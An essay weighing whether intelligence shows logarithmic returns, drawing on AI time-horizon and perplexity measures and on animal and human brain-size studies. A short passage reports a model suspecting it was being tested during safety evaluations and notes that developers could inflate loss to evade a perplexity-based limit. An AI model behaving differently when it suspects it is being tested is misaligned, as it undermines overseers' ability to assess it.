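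*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combined METR's figures with estimates of training compute and found that models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about five times longer. The fit explained 73 percent of the variation. When the analysis included only four GPT models, the increase was 3.2 times. Neither number isolates the effect of compute, because newer models also had better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks. A model's release date predicted its time horizon better than its training compute did.

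METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning used more of developers' compute. It doesn't seem to have slowed yet. After METR updated its measurements in November 2026, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

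If effective compute also grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, time horizons are growing roughly in proportion to it, so returns are linear by that measure. Over the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, which implies logarithmic returns. Both growth rates are rough, but the two measures are compatible. They would agree exactly if each extra point on the index multiplied the time horizon by the same factor.

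The measures don't agree exactly. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth on the index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. Results on a single measure also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. This raised the ratio between the two from 26 to 61.

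### What time horizons leave out

A long task is usually harder in other ways too. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's short tasks tend to be easy ones like searching the web, while the long ones require specialist knowledge and more skill at solving problems. METR's data support this objection. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. The model evidently lacked some of the necessary skills, and it wouldn't gain them by making fewer errors on the steps it can already do.

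METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are things like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

Good measurements of very long tasks are scarce. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had times from people who had done them, and the rest were estimates. By May, METR was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests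 of AI and judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. The slower growth matters more here than the size of the gap, because a constant ratio would leave the growth rate unchanged. If the slower growth continues, task length will show much weaker returns in ordinary work than in METR's tests.

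### The case for a logarithmic scale

Any order-preserving scale is permissible, but some are more convenient. The main argument for putting compute on a logarithmic scale is that it makes benchmark curves simple. Suppose that the odds of success on a benchmark are proportional to compute, and that a model with 100 units of compute scores 50 percent. A model then needs about 11 units to score 10 percent and 900 to score 90 percent. Going from 10 to 50 percent takes about 89 more units, while going from 50 to 90 percent takes 800 more, so the curve is lopsided on an ordinary axis. Both steps multiply compute by nine, so they cover equal distances on a logarithmic axis and the curve is symmetrical.

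The widths of the curves are also easier to compare on a logarithmic axis. If a harder benchmark requires a thousand times as much compute for a score of 50 percent, its climb is a thousand times wider on an ordinary axis but the same width on a logarithmic one. Real benchmarks vary in width even on a logarithmic axis, but most go from nearly impossible to nearly solved over half to two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

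Psychologists find a similar curve in people. In item response theory, a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises along an S-curve as their ability increases. In August 2026, a defender of the logarithmic scale argued from these observations that the logarithm of effective compute is the natural counterpart of IQ.

A critic replied that the curves look this way because of how people make benchmarks. Nobody releases a test that AI has already mastered, and designers mix easy and hard problems so that scores rise gradually. On any fixed test, a better score also leaves less room for improvement. The critic thought the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving.

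The defender answered that the logarithmic scale still gives the simplest description, because a symmetrical curve of roughly constant width then fits many tests. An ordinary scale needs a lopsided curve with a different width for each test.

This answer explains why the scale is convenient but doesn't fully resolve the objection. If designers aim for tests that last a year or two, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, each test will span about the same range on a logarithmic scale of compute, whether or not that scale reflects anything deeper about intelligence. Evidence from tasks that nobody calibrated to AI progress is more persuasive. For instance, the rules of Hex are much older than Andy Jones's AI players, yet the players' strength still rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

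Item response theory doesn't settle the matter either. In its simplest version, a person with ability c answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − d))). If we define a = e^c and b = e^d, the same probability is a / (a + b). The two formulas make identical predictions, so test results alone can't determine whether to call c or a intelligence. Yet adding one point to c multiplies a by about 2.7, so if c rises with the logarithm of compute, a rises as a power of compute.

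The defender later conceded that the analogy with IQ was unjustified. The most widely used IQ scales don't come from these S-curves. Test makers rank people and then assign scores so that the results form a bell curve, whatever the spacing of the underlying abilities. The human range is also narrow enough that several scales fit it about equally well.

Another critic pointed to the power law for loss and cited evidence that benchmark scores rise in a straight line as models get better at compressing text. The defender replied that almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range. Over a longer range, scores on a benchmark follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the reducible loss. That seems right for individual benchmarks, but it leaves open whether loss is a better measure of intelligence.

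### The dispute over perplexity

By late 2026, AI developers were arguing about how to measure ability because they wanted a yardstick for limiting how capable AI becomes. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

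Eight days earlier, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for using perplexity because it covers a very broad range of abilities with one number, doesn't level off at 100 percent as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures as the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

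Measured by loss, the whole advance from GPT-3.5 to groundbreaking mathematics is a 23 percent fall. The next step, from 0.76 to 0.69, would be a fall of only 9 percent. The share of the reducible loss it would remove depends on the loss of a perfect predictor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's test data. That share would be 27 percent if a perfect predictor's loss were 0.50, and 64 percent if it were 0.65.

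Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, gives the loss of each Claude model and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Claude model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
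| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so Anthropic's numbers aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Among the Anthropic models listed, lower loss generally goes with a higher score, but the relation isn't fixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss as 3.5 Sonnet but scored 10.5 points higher. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Each 0.01 fall in loss came with about 10 more points on the index from 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, but fewer than 7 from Fable 5 to the November model.

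Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan therefore treats loss as a rough lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper bound. Because customers don't pay for low loss, developers could also make their losses look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how they end a training run. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero.

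Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less. But the largest was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested, so Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also assess finished models with a measure such as the Epoch index, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much they speed up AI research.

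Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in AI isn't captured by loss. Using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the top scores among such models rose by 13.3 points a year overall. So about half of the progress, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent, didn't show up in perplexity. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity led their developers to put all their effort into other methods.

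Toby Ord raised the concern that the sharp fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 might be an artifact of measurement. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's results count somewhat against this explanation, since they were much the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other text. Mowshowitz also doubts that the fall is an artifact, though OpenAI admits that it tested its models on only a small amount of text.

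### What a superhuman gap would look like

The table uses the estimates so far to compare what a thousandfold increase in training compute would do on each measure of ability. The loss row starts from Chinchilla and uses the corrected constants, and the benchmark rows use Epoch AI's slopes for WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

| Yardstick | Effect of a thousandfold increase in training compute |
|---|---|
| Total pre-training loss | falls by about 6 percent |
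| Reducible loss | falls by about 71 percent |
| Score on a benchmark like ARC-AGI that starts at 95% | rises to almost 100% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | rises by about 27 points |
| Odds of success on a hard benchmark | multiply by about 9 to 290 |
| METR time horizon | multiplies by about 34 to 120 |

The last row probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because it also includes the effect of better algorithms. Even so, people could read this table as evidence either that a thousandfold increase hardly matters or that it changes everything.

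Some of these measures would also stop working above the human level. A benchmark on which the best people already score nearly 100 percent can't show how far an AI surpasses them, and an index built from many benchmarks can do so only if someone writes problems that the best people usually fail. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people, so they can't cover tasks that no person can do. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* suggests that a weak superintelligence might do tasks that take a person 100 years, and a strong one tasks that take 5,000 years, but says that the measure breaks down at such lengths.

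Perplexity has the opposite problem, because AI passed people on it years ago. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token in ordinary web text and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which could do very few of the jobs people do. So we can't infer from a lower perplexity how far AI exceeds people at science, politics or anything else they care about. Mowshowitz quotes a related complaint by Yudkowsky about OpenAI's chart, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

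## Do primates with bigger brains think better?

Primate species with larger brains do better, on average, on tests of learning, attention and self-control. In the best data, scores rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of brain size, so returns to brain size seem to be logarithmic too. But the tests are simple, and brain size predicts ability much less well when birds, elephants and whales are included.

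### Brain size and body size

Larger animals tend to have larger brains, and biologists long assumed that a big body simply needs more brain to run it. Many therefore compared species by encephalization quotient (EQ):

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^0.67)

Both masses are in grams, and the denominator is the brain mass of a typical mammal of the same body mass. For a 65-kilogram mammal, that is about 200 grams, so a human brain of 1,460 grams gives an EQ of 7.3.

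Humans have by far the highest EQ of any species, which helped make the measure popular, but some of its other rankings are odd. The African elephant has an EQ of only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel's (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014, *The elephant brain in numbers*). Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than great apes, although the apes are more flexible thinkers.

Robert Deaner and colleagues tested EQ against simpler measures in primates in *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability* (2007). They already had a score of general ability for each species, based on a broad range of tasks, and they compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted it. According to Grand Valley State University's announcement of the results, *Bigger Is Smarter!*, overall brain size was a good predictor, but the measures that corrected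 for body size were not. The size of the neocortex, the outer layer that scientists often treat as the thinking part of the brain, was also a good predictor.

Deaner thought that some brain tissue probably serves the body. That could explain why there is no consistent sex difference in IQ even though men have larger brains than women on average, and why elephants and whales have larger brains than people. But he thought that correcting completely for body size also removes real differences in intelligence.

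Large primates have large brains, so it is also hard to be sure that the brain is what matters. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* later reanalyzed Deaner's data and found that body size predicted ability even better than brain size did. It also described the data as neither accurate nor comprehensive. Deaner's team had relied on tests that many laboratories had each run in their own way, so the obvious next step was to give many species the same test.

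### Self-control in 36 species

MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, tested 567 animals of 36 species, mostly primates, on two tasks that require an animal to hold back an obvious but useless movement.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The researchers then gave it ten tries with a transparent tube. It had to resist reaching straight for the food, which would only bump its hand or beak against the wall.

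In the A-not-B task, an animal found food in the same container three consecutive times. The experimenter then put food there again but moved it, in full view, to a container at the other end of the row. The animal had only one try, and it passed if it looked in the new place first.

Among primates, brain volume explained 55 to 68 percent of the variation in species' scores, depending on the task. Brain volume corrected for body size explained only 18 to 30 percent. Brain volume also predicted primates' scores better than body mass did, which partly addresses the worry about Deaner's data. Across all 36 species, though, MacLean and colleagues found no meaningful difference between these last two predictors.

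Diet was an even better predictor than brain size. A model by MacLean and colleagues that included both explained 80 percent of the variation among primates, and the number of kinds of food a species eats had about twice the independent effect of brain volume. A varied diet may favor clever animals, or it may supply the energy for a large brain. Either way, an analysis of brain size alone would attribute some of the effect of diet to brain size.

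The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the study and the lowest score of any species on the A-not-B task. Brain volume clearly predicted scores on that task when the elephant was excluded, but the relation was much weaker when it was included. Each elephant had only one try, and MacLean and colleagues advise extreme caution about a result from one task. But the elephant is also the only animal in the study with a brain larger than a great ape's, so excluding it leaves no data on brains that large.

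Critics also doubt that the tasks measure self-control. Psychologists usually reserve the term for turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which is harder than holding back a movement. *The comparative science of "self-control"* therefore argues that the results give no insight into how self-control evolved. The results still seem to reflect something broader than skill at the tasks, because primates that scored well also have more reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and deception in the wild.

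### Short-term memory and the logarithm

A project called ManyPrimates gave a memory test to 421 primates from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, waited 0, 15 or 30 seconds, and let the animal choose. The project also tested whether 11 features of a species' way of life, including group size, diet and home range size, predicted its scores, and none did.

van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, took the same scores and compared them with brain size. Larger-brained species did better, and EQ again predicted nothing. With all 41 species the result was only just statistically significant, and it ceased to be so after a correction for multiple tests. But many species had only a few animals in the study, so their averages were unreliable. As van Schaik and colleagues dropped the species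 with the fewest animals, the fit improved steadily. For the 11 species with at least ten animals each, it was nearly perfect.

Both this study and MacLean's used the logarithm of brain size, so a straight line on their charts is itself a pattern of logarithmic returns. For the 11 best-measured species, the line is

score = 0.137 + 0.114 × ln(brain mass in grams)

A brain ten times larger therefore adds about 26 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 35, and a brain twice as large adds about 8. The table gives the line's predicted scores for various brain sizes. The human figure is an extrapolation, since no people took the test.

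| Species | Brain mass | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 65% |
| Baboon | 152 g | 71% |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 83% |
| Human | 1,460 g | 97% |

So a "bigger is better" result in these studies already assumes that each extra gram of brain adds less than the last. A baboon's brain is 59 grams heavier than a monkey's, which adds 6 points. The same increase to a chimpanzee's brain would add only about 1.4 points.

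A power law would fit the scores about as well as a logarithm. If it matched the logarithmic curve at 9 grams and at a chimpanzee's 449 grams, its exponent would be about 0.2, and the two curves would never differ by more than about 4 points between those sizes. The test is too noisy to distinguish them. A straight line against brain mass through the same two points would be about 17 points too low in the middle, so linear returns fit much worse. The data therefore support steeply diminishing returns on this test but don't show that they are exactly logarithmic.

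The test may not measure memory, either. Larger-brained species already scored higher with no delay, and their scores fell at the same rate as other species' scores as the delay grew. If their advantage were simply better memory, all species should have scored about the same with no delay, and the gap should have widened with longer delays. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that the larger-brained animals were better at paying attention to where the food went.

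### Where the tests run out

Like the AI benchmarks discussed earlier, these tests have a limited range. An animal that picks one of three cups at random is right 33 percent of the time, and the highest possible score is 100 percent. The line for the memory test reaches chance at a brain of about 6 grams and a perfect score at about 1,900 grams, so it must level off at both ends.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyzed the A-not-B scores and found that monkeys and apes were the only group that did significantly better than chance. Rodents, birds, and lemurs and their relatives did not, although the sample included few species of each. If most small-brained species are guessing, their scores can't be used to compare their abilities, and part of the trend across all species comes from the gap between animals that can do the task and those that can't.

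The cylinder task has the opposite problem, because great apes already score close to 100 percent. A species vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees could outscore them by only a point or two.

This makes the primate studies a poor guide to the human–ape gap. The memory line puts people 14 points above chimpanzees, but almost any adult could find the food every time, and a perfect score wouldn't measure the abilities needed for calculus or government. We would need tests that chimpanzees usually fail and people sometimes fail, but very few tasks suit both species.

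### Counting neurons

Brain size may matter mainly because larger brains have more neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped invent a fast way to count neurons, has long argued that the number of neurons explains differences in ability better than brain size does.

In her method, researchers grind a piece of brain into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stir it until it is uniform, dye the DNA, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. An antibody that sticks to neuron nuclei shows what share of the cells were neurons. Because the soup is uniform, it doesn't matter that neurons are crowded in some parts of the brain and sparse in others.

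The counts revealed that primates build large brains differently from other mammals. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains grow, so a larger brain has fewer of them per gram. In primates they stay about the same size. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give the relation for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that does much of the work of thinking:

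- In primates, the mass of the cortex grows as the 1.087th power of its number of neurons. A cortex ten times heavier has about 8 times as many.
- In other mammals, it grows as the 1.576th power. A cortex ten times heavier has only about 4 times as many.

This table combines their figures with those of Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. The gorilla's count is an estimate from the size of its brain.

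| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Cortical neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
| Gorilla | 574 g | about 9 billion | 16 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion | 14 million |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion | 19 million |
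| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | 18 million |

By this measure, humans rank first, followed by great apes, then elephants and whales, then monkeys. A baboon has nearly as many cortical neurons as a minke whale, though the whale's brain is 18 times heavier.

The human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size. If anything it has fewer, since one formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion in the cortex from the mass of the whole brain. So humans have more neurons because they have a large primate brain, not because its cells are packed in a special way. In these figures, a human brain is 3.3 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's but has only about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons, a difference of 0.5 orders of magnitude in mass but 0.4 in neurons.

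### The elephant and the whale

The elephant is a less clear case than the table implies. Its brain contains 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person's, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to control movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues speculate that the elephant needs them to control its trunk. They had previously proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best guide to ability. By that measure an elephant should be far more intelligent than a person, so after the count they emphasized the cortex alone. That change is reasonable, but the elephant's count can't independently support it, because it prompted the change. If the Asian elephant's cortex resembles its African relative's, it has more neurons than a baboon's or a rhesus monkey's, so the number of cortical neurons doesn't explain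 the Asian elephant's A-not-B score either.

Scientists disagreed about how many cortical neurons whales have. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined thin slices of minke whale brain under a microscope and estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new figure. Similar work on the pilot whale gave more than 37 billion, over twice the human number. If those estimates were right, either neuron counts would be a very poor guide to intelligence or whales would be far more intelligent than anyone has shown.

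Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the older studies sampled too little tissue. The minke whale estimate was based on at most 215 neurons per brain, from 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000. Undersampling is a convincing explanation because the older study's count of other brain cells, which are far more numerous in whales and so easier to sample, was fairly close to the new count.

The new figure still comes from doubling the count for half of one whale's brain, just as the elephant's comes from half of one elephant's brain. Such counts can differ by up to half between individuals of the same species, but that isn't nearly enough to turn 3 billion into 13 billion. Whale neurons may also contribute less to thinking than primate neurons do. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and fewer points of contact than giraffe neurons, and they contain a protein that probably helps them produce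 the heat a brain needs in cold water.

### The dispute over neuron counts

In 2023, Herculano-Houzel used estimated neuron counts to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was about as intelligent as some monkeys. The debate over this claim soon became a debate about whether neuron counts can predict ability at all.

In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) respond to Jensen and colleagues, who had criticized their earlier argument against the claim. All three groups accept that ability and neuron counts are related. Jensen's group calls the number of forebrain neurons the best available brain-based guide to the abilities of birds and mammals, though it agrees that nobody can reliably count a dinosaur's neurons. Caspar and colleagues reply that the relation is too noisy for predictions about a particular species. They checked 16 articles that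 Jensen's group had cited as evidence and found that none used neuron counts directly. Most emphasized brain size relative to body size.

They also argue that neuron counts largely reflect body size. Body mass explains about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neurons among mammals and about 90 percent among primates. If neurons were mainly for thinking, we wouldn't expect their number to follow body weight so closely. Male southern elephant seals, for instance, have brains about 60 percent heavier than those of females, but nobody thinks the males are that much smarter.

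This objection has merit, but it can't fully explain the differences among great apes, because gorillas are heavier than people and have only about half as many cortical neurons. Caspar and colleagues had also cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than people but no greater intelligence. They withdrew this argument, one of their best counterexamples, after the new minke whale count.

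Tests on primates can't show whether brain size or neuron count matters more for thinking, because primates add neurons so regularly as their brains grow. Van Schaik and colleagues left neuron counts out of their analysis because estimates of them correlate with brain size at more than 0.98. Only comparisons with distant groups like birds can separate the two.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the premise of these comparisons, that intelligence is a single quantity that different species have in different amounts. They argue that the way an animal thinks depends on its senses and its body. They compare the debate over brain measures to an argument about whether engine size or number of cylinders is the better guide to how engines work. Both may predict acceleration, but neither explains much about how a car engine differs from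 a jet.

One of their examples is the A-not-B task, which psychologists first developed for babies. A baby that fails can pass if an experimenter puts weights on its arms partway through or stands it up instead of letting it sit, though neither change improves its brain. A low score may therefore reflect how the baby moves as much as what it understands, and the same could be true of an elephant.

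The criticism most weakens comparisons between very different animals, such as apes and octopuses. It matters less for comparisons among monkeys and apes, which have similar eyes and hands, and it doesn't explain why larger-brained primates do better on several unrelated tests. Still, the criticism makes it hard to defend any single ladder of intelligence from mouse to chimpanzee to human, including the one on which people sometimes place AI.

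### Birds

Crows and their relatives are the clearest exception to the rule that bigger brains do better. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, the birds matched great apes on MacLean's cylinder task, although an ape's brain is tens of times heavier. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a bird with an even smaller brain also did well on it.

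Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons tightly. A parrot or songbird brain has on average about twice as many neurons as a primate brain of the same size. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, a survey of reptiles and birds that also uses data on mammals, concludes that the same change in brain size may not change processing power equally in different groups. Density may also have benefits of its own. In *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, which examined how well animals tell larger amounts from smaller ones, neuron density was one of the two best predictors of a species' performance.

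But twice the density can't make up for a brain tens of times smaller, so crows still have far fewer neurons than apes. Either bird brains get more ability out of each neuron, or the cylinder task is too easy to show how far ahead the apes are, or both. Apes and crows both score close to the maximum, so their scores reveal little about which is more able.

Parrots add to the doubts about the task. They are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, which is the more demanding kind of self-control, yet they do poorly with the transparent cylinder. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* considers both explanations. If the task is a poor measure, its results are weak evidence both for and against MacLean's pattern.

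### Breeding fish for bigger brains

All the evidence so far is correlational. Species with large brains also tend to live longer, grow larger and eat more varied food, and any of these could help explain their scores. The best test of whether a larger brain causes better thinking is to change the brain's size and see whether thinking changes.

A team at Stockholm University bred guppies, small freshwater fish that reproduce quickly, for brain size relative to body size. Over several generations, the researchers selected for larger brains in three lines and smaller brains in three others. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) examined 53 females from the fifth generation. The large-brained fish had brains 15.4 percent heavier than those of the small-brained fish, with 11.9 percent more neurons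 at about the same density. The forebrain gained neurons along with the rest of the brain.

In earlier experiments, fish from the large-brained lines did better at learning to tell numbers apart, finding their way through mazes, choosing mates and avoiding predators. They also adapted faster when researchers reversed which choice earned a reward. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision doesn't explain these results.

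The experiment shows that natural selection can improve several abilities at once by enlarging the brain. It doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of neurons, because breeding for one trait can change others too. The increase was also very small. It was 15.4 percent, or 0.06 orders of magnitude, which is about an eighth of the step from chimpanzee to human, so the experiment can't show whether returns stay strong over larger increases. The result also doesn't hold in every species. Caspar and colleagues cite a study in which laboratory mice with more neurons did no better. Differences in brain size among people are another test of the same idea, with far better measures of ability.

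### The costs of a larger brain

Even if larger brains help, most animals don't have them, partly because brains get harder to build and run as they grow. That difficulty may also explain some of the diminishing returns.

Wiring takes up a growing share of the space as brains get larger. Neurons communicate through long fibers called axons, which make up most of the brain's white matter, while the grey matter contains most of the cell bodies. Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski found in 2000 that, across mammals, the volume of white matter grows as about the 1.23rd power of the volume of grey matter, so ten times the grey matter comes with about 17 times the white matter. If each neuron linked directly to the same fraction of all the others, the number of links would grow a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in neurons, so large brains must have proportionally fewer long connections.

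A brain with ten times the volume is also about 2.15 times as wide, so a signal takes 2.15 times as long to cross it. Thicker axons can avoid this delay, because signal speed in insulated axons rises roughly in proportion to their width. But an axon that is 2.15 times as long and 2.15 times as thick takes up ten times the space (2.15 × 2.15 × 2.15), so the larger brain has room for no more of these fast long-distance connections than the smaller one, even with many times the neurons. A large brain must therefore communicate more slowly or do more of its work in local regions that exchange less information.

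Energy is the most immediate limit on an animal's brain size. The human brain already uses a fifth of a resting person's energy, so ten times as many neurons, each using the same amount, would need twice as much as the whole resting body uses now. The guppies' larger brains also involved a trade-off. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues found in 2013 that the large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring in their first brood.

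Natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the extra food it needs and the loss of offspring outweigh the benefit, which can happen while more neurons would still improve thinking. So the fact that no primate has a brain much larger than a person's is weak evidence that human intelligence is near a limit. Computers also face limits on wiring, delay and power, but signals in a data center travel more than a million times faster than in a typical slow axon, and a data center can be supplied with far more energy than any animal could eat.

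## Are people with bigger brains more intelligent?

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. The correlation is about 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that brain size predicts the score exactly. Everyone can take the same test, which avoids a major problem with comparing species. But people's brains vary so little in size that these results are a weak guide to how intelligent a much larger brain would be.

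### What brain scans show

Until the late 1980s, researchers usually had to estimate brain size from the outside of the head. MRI scans then let them measure it in living people. A 1991 study scanned 40 college students and found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence, but estimates fell as samples grew. A 2005 review of 1,530 people found a correlation of 0.33, and a 2015 review of about 8,000 people found 0.24.

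*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) extended the same team's 2015 review to more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24 for healthy people. The team repeated the calculation in hundreds of defensible ways, changing which studies they included and how they combined them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were in the 0.20s. They suspect that even these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers are more likely to publish strong correlations than weak ones.

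*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) avoided that bias by registering its analysis in advance. It used scans of 13,608 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 after adjusting for age, sex, height and ancestry. The intelligence test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, so luck affected the scores. Correcting for that raises the correlation to about 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used a later release of the same database and combined four tests, which gave a correlation of 0.276.

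Some researchers have argued for a correlation of 0.40, based on healthy people who took the most thorough tests. When Pietschnig and colleagues applied the same criteria to the larger set of studies, they got 0.34. A range of 0.2 to 0.3 covers most credible estimates, though the best tests may justify a slightly higher figure.

### What the correlation means for two people

With a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (SD) larger than average has an expected IQ 0.24 SDs above average, or 3.6 points. IQ would still vary almost as much among people with the same brain size as it does in the whole population, with an SD of 14.6 points instead of 15.

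If you guess that the larger-brained of two strangers has the higher IQ, you will be right about 58 percent of the time, assuming both traits follow a bell curve. That figure would be 56 percent at a correlation of 0.2 and 60 percent at 0.3.

Brain size can account for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ, a figure that comes from squaring the correlation. If two people's IQs differ by 10 points, brain size accounts on average for about 0.6 points of the gap. Pietschnig and colleagues give 0.9 points, but that seems to be 6 percent of a 15-point gap.

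### How much of it is causal?

Wealthier parents might give their children both better food, which helps the brain grow, and better schools, which raise test scores. Nave and colleagues adjusted for where people were born and how deprived their neighborhoods were, and the correlation stayed at 0.19. But their neighborhood data only covered where people lived as adults, which is an imperfect guide to their childhoods.

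Siblings make a better comparison than unrelated people because they usually grow up in the same home. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain also tended to score higher on intelligence tests. Earlier studies had missed this, but each had fewer than 100 people.

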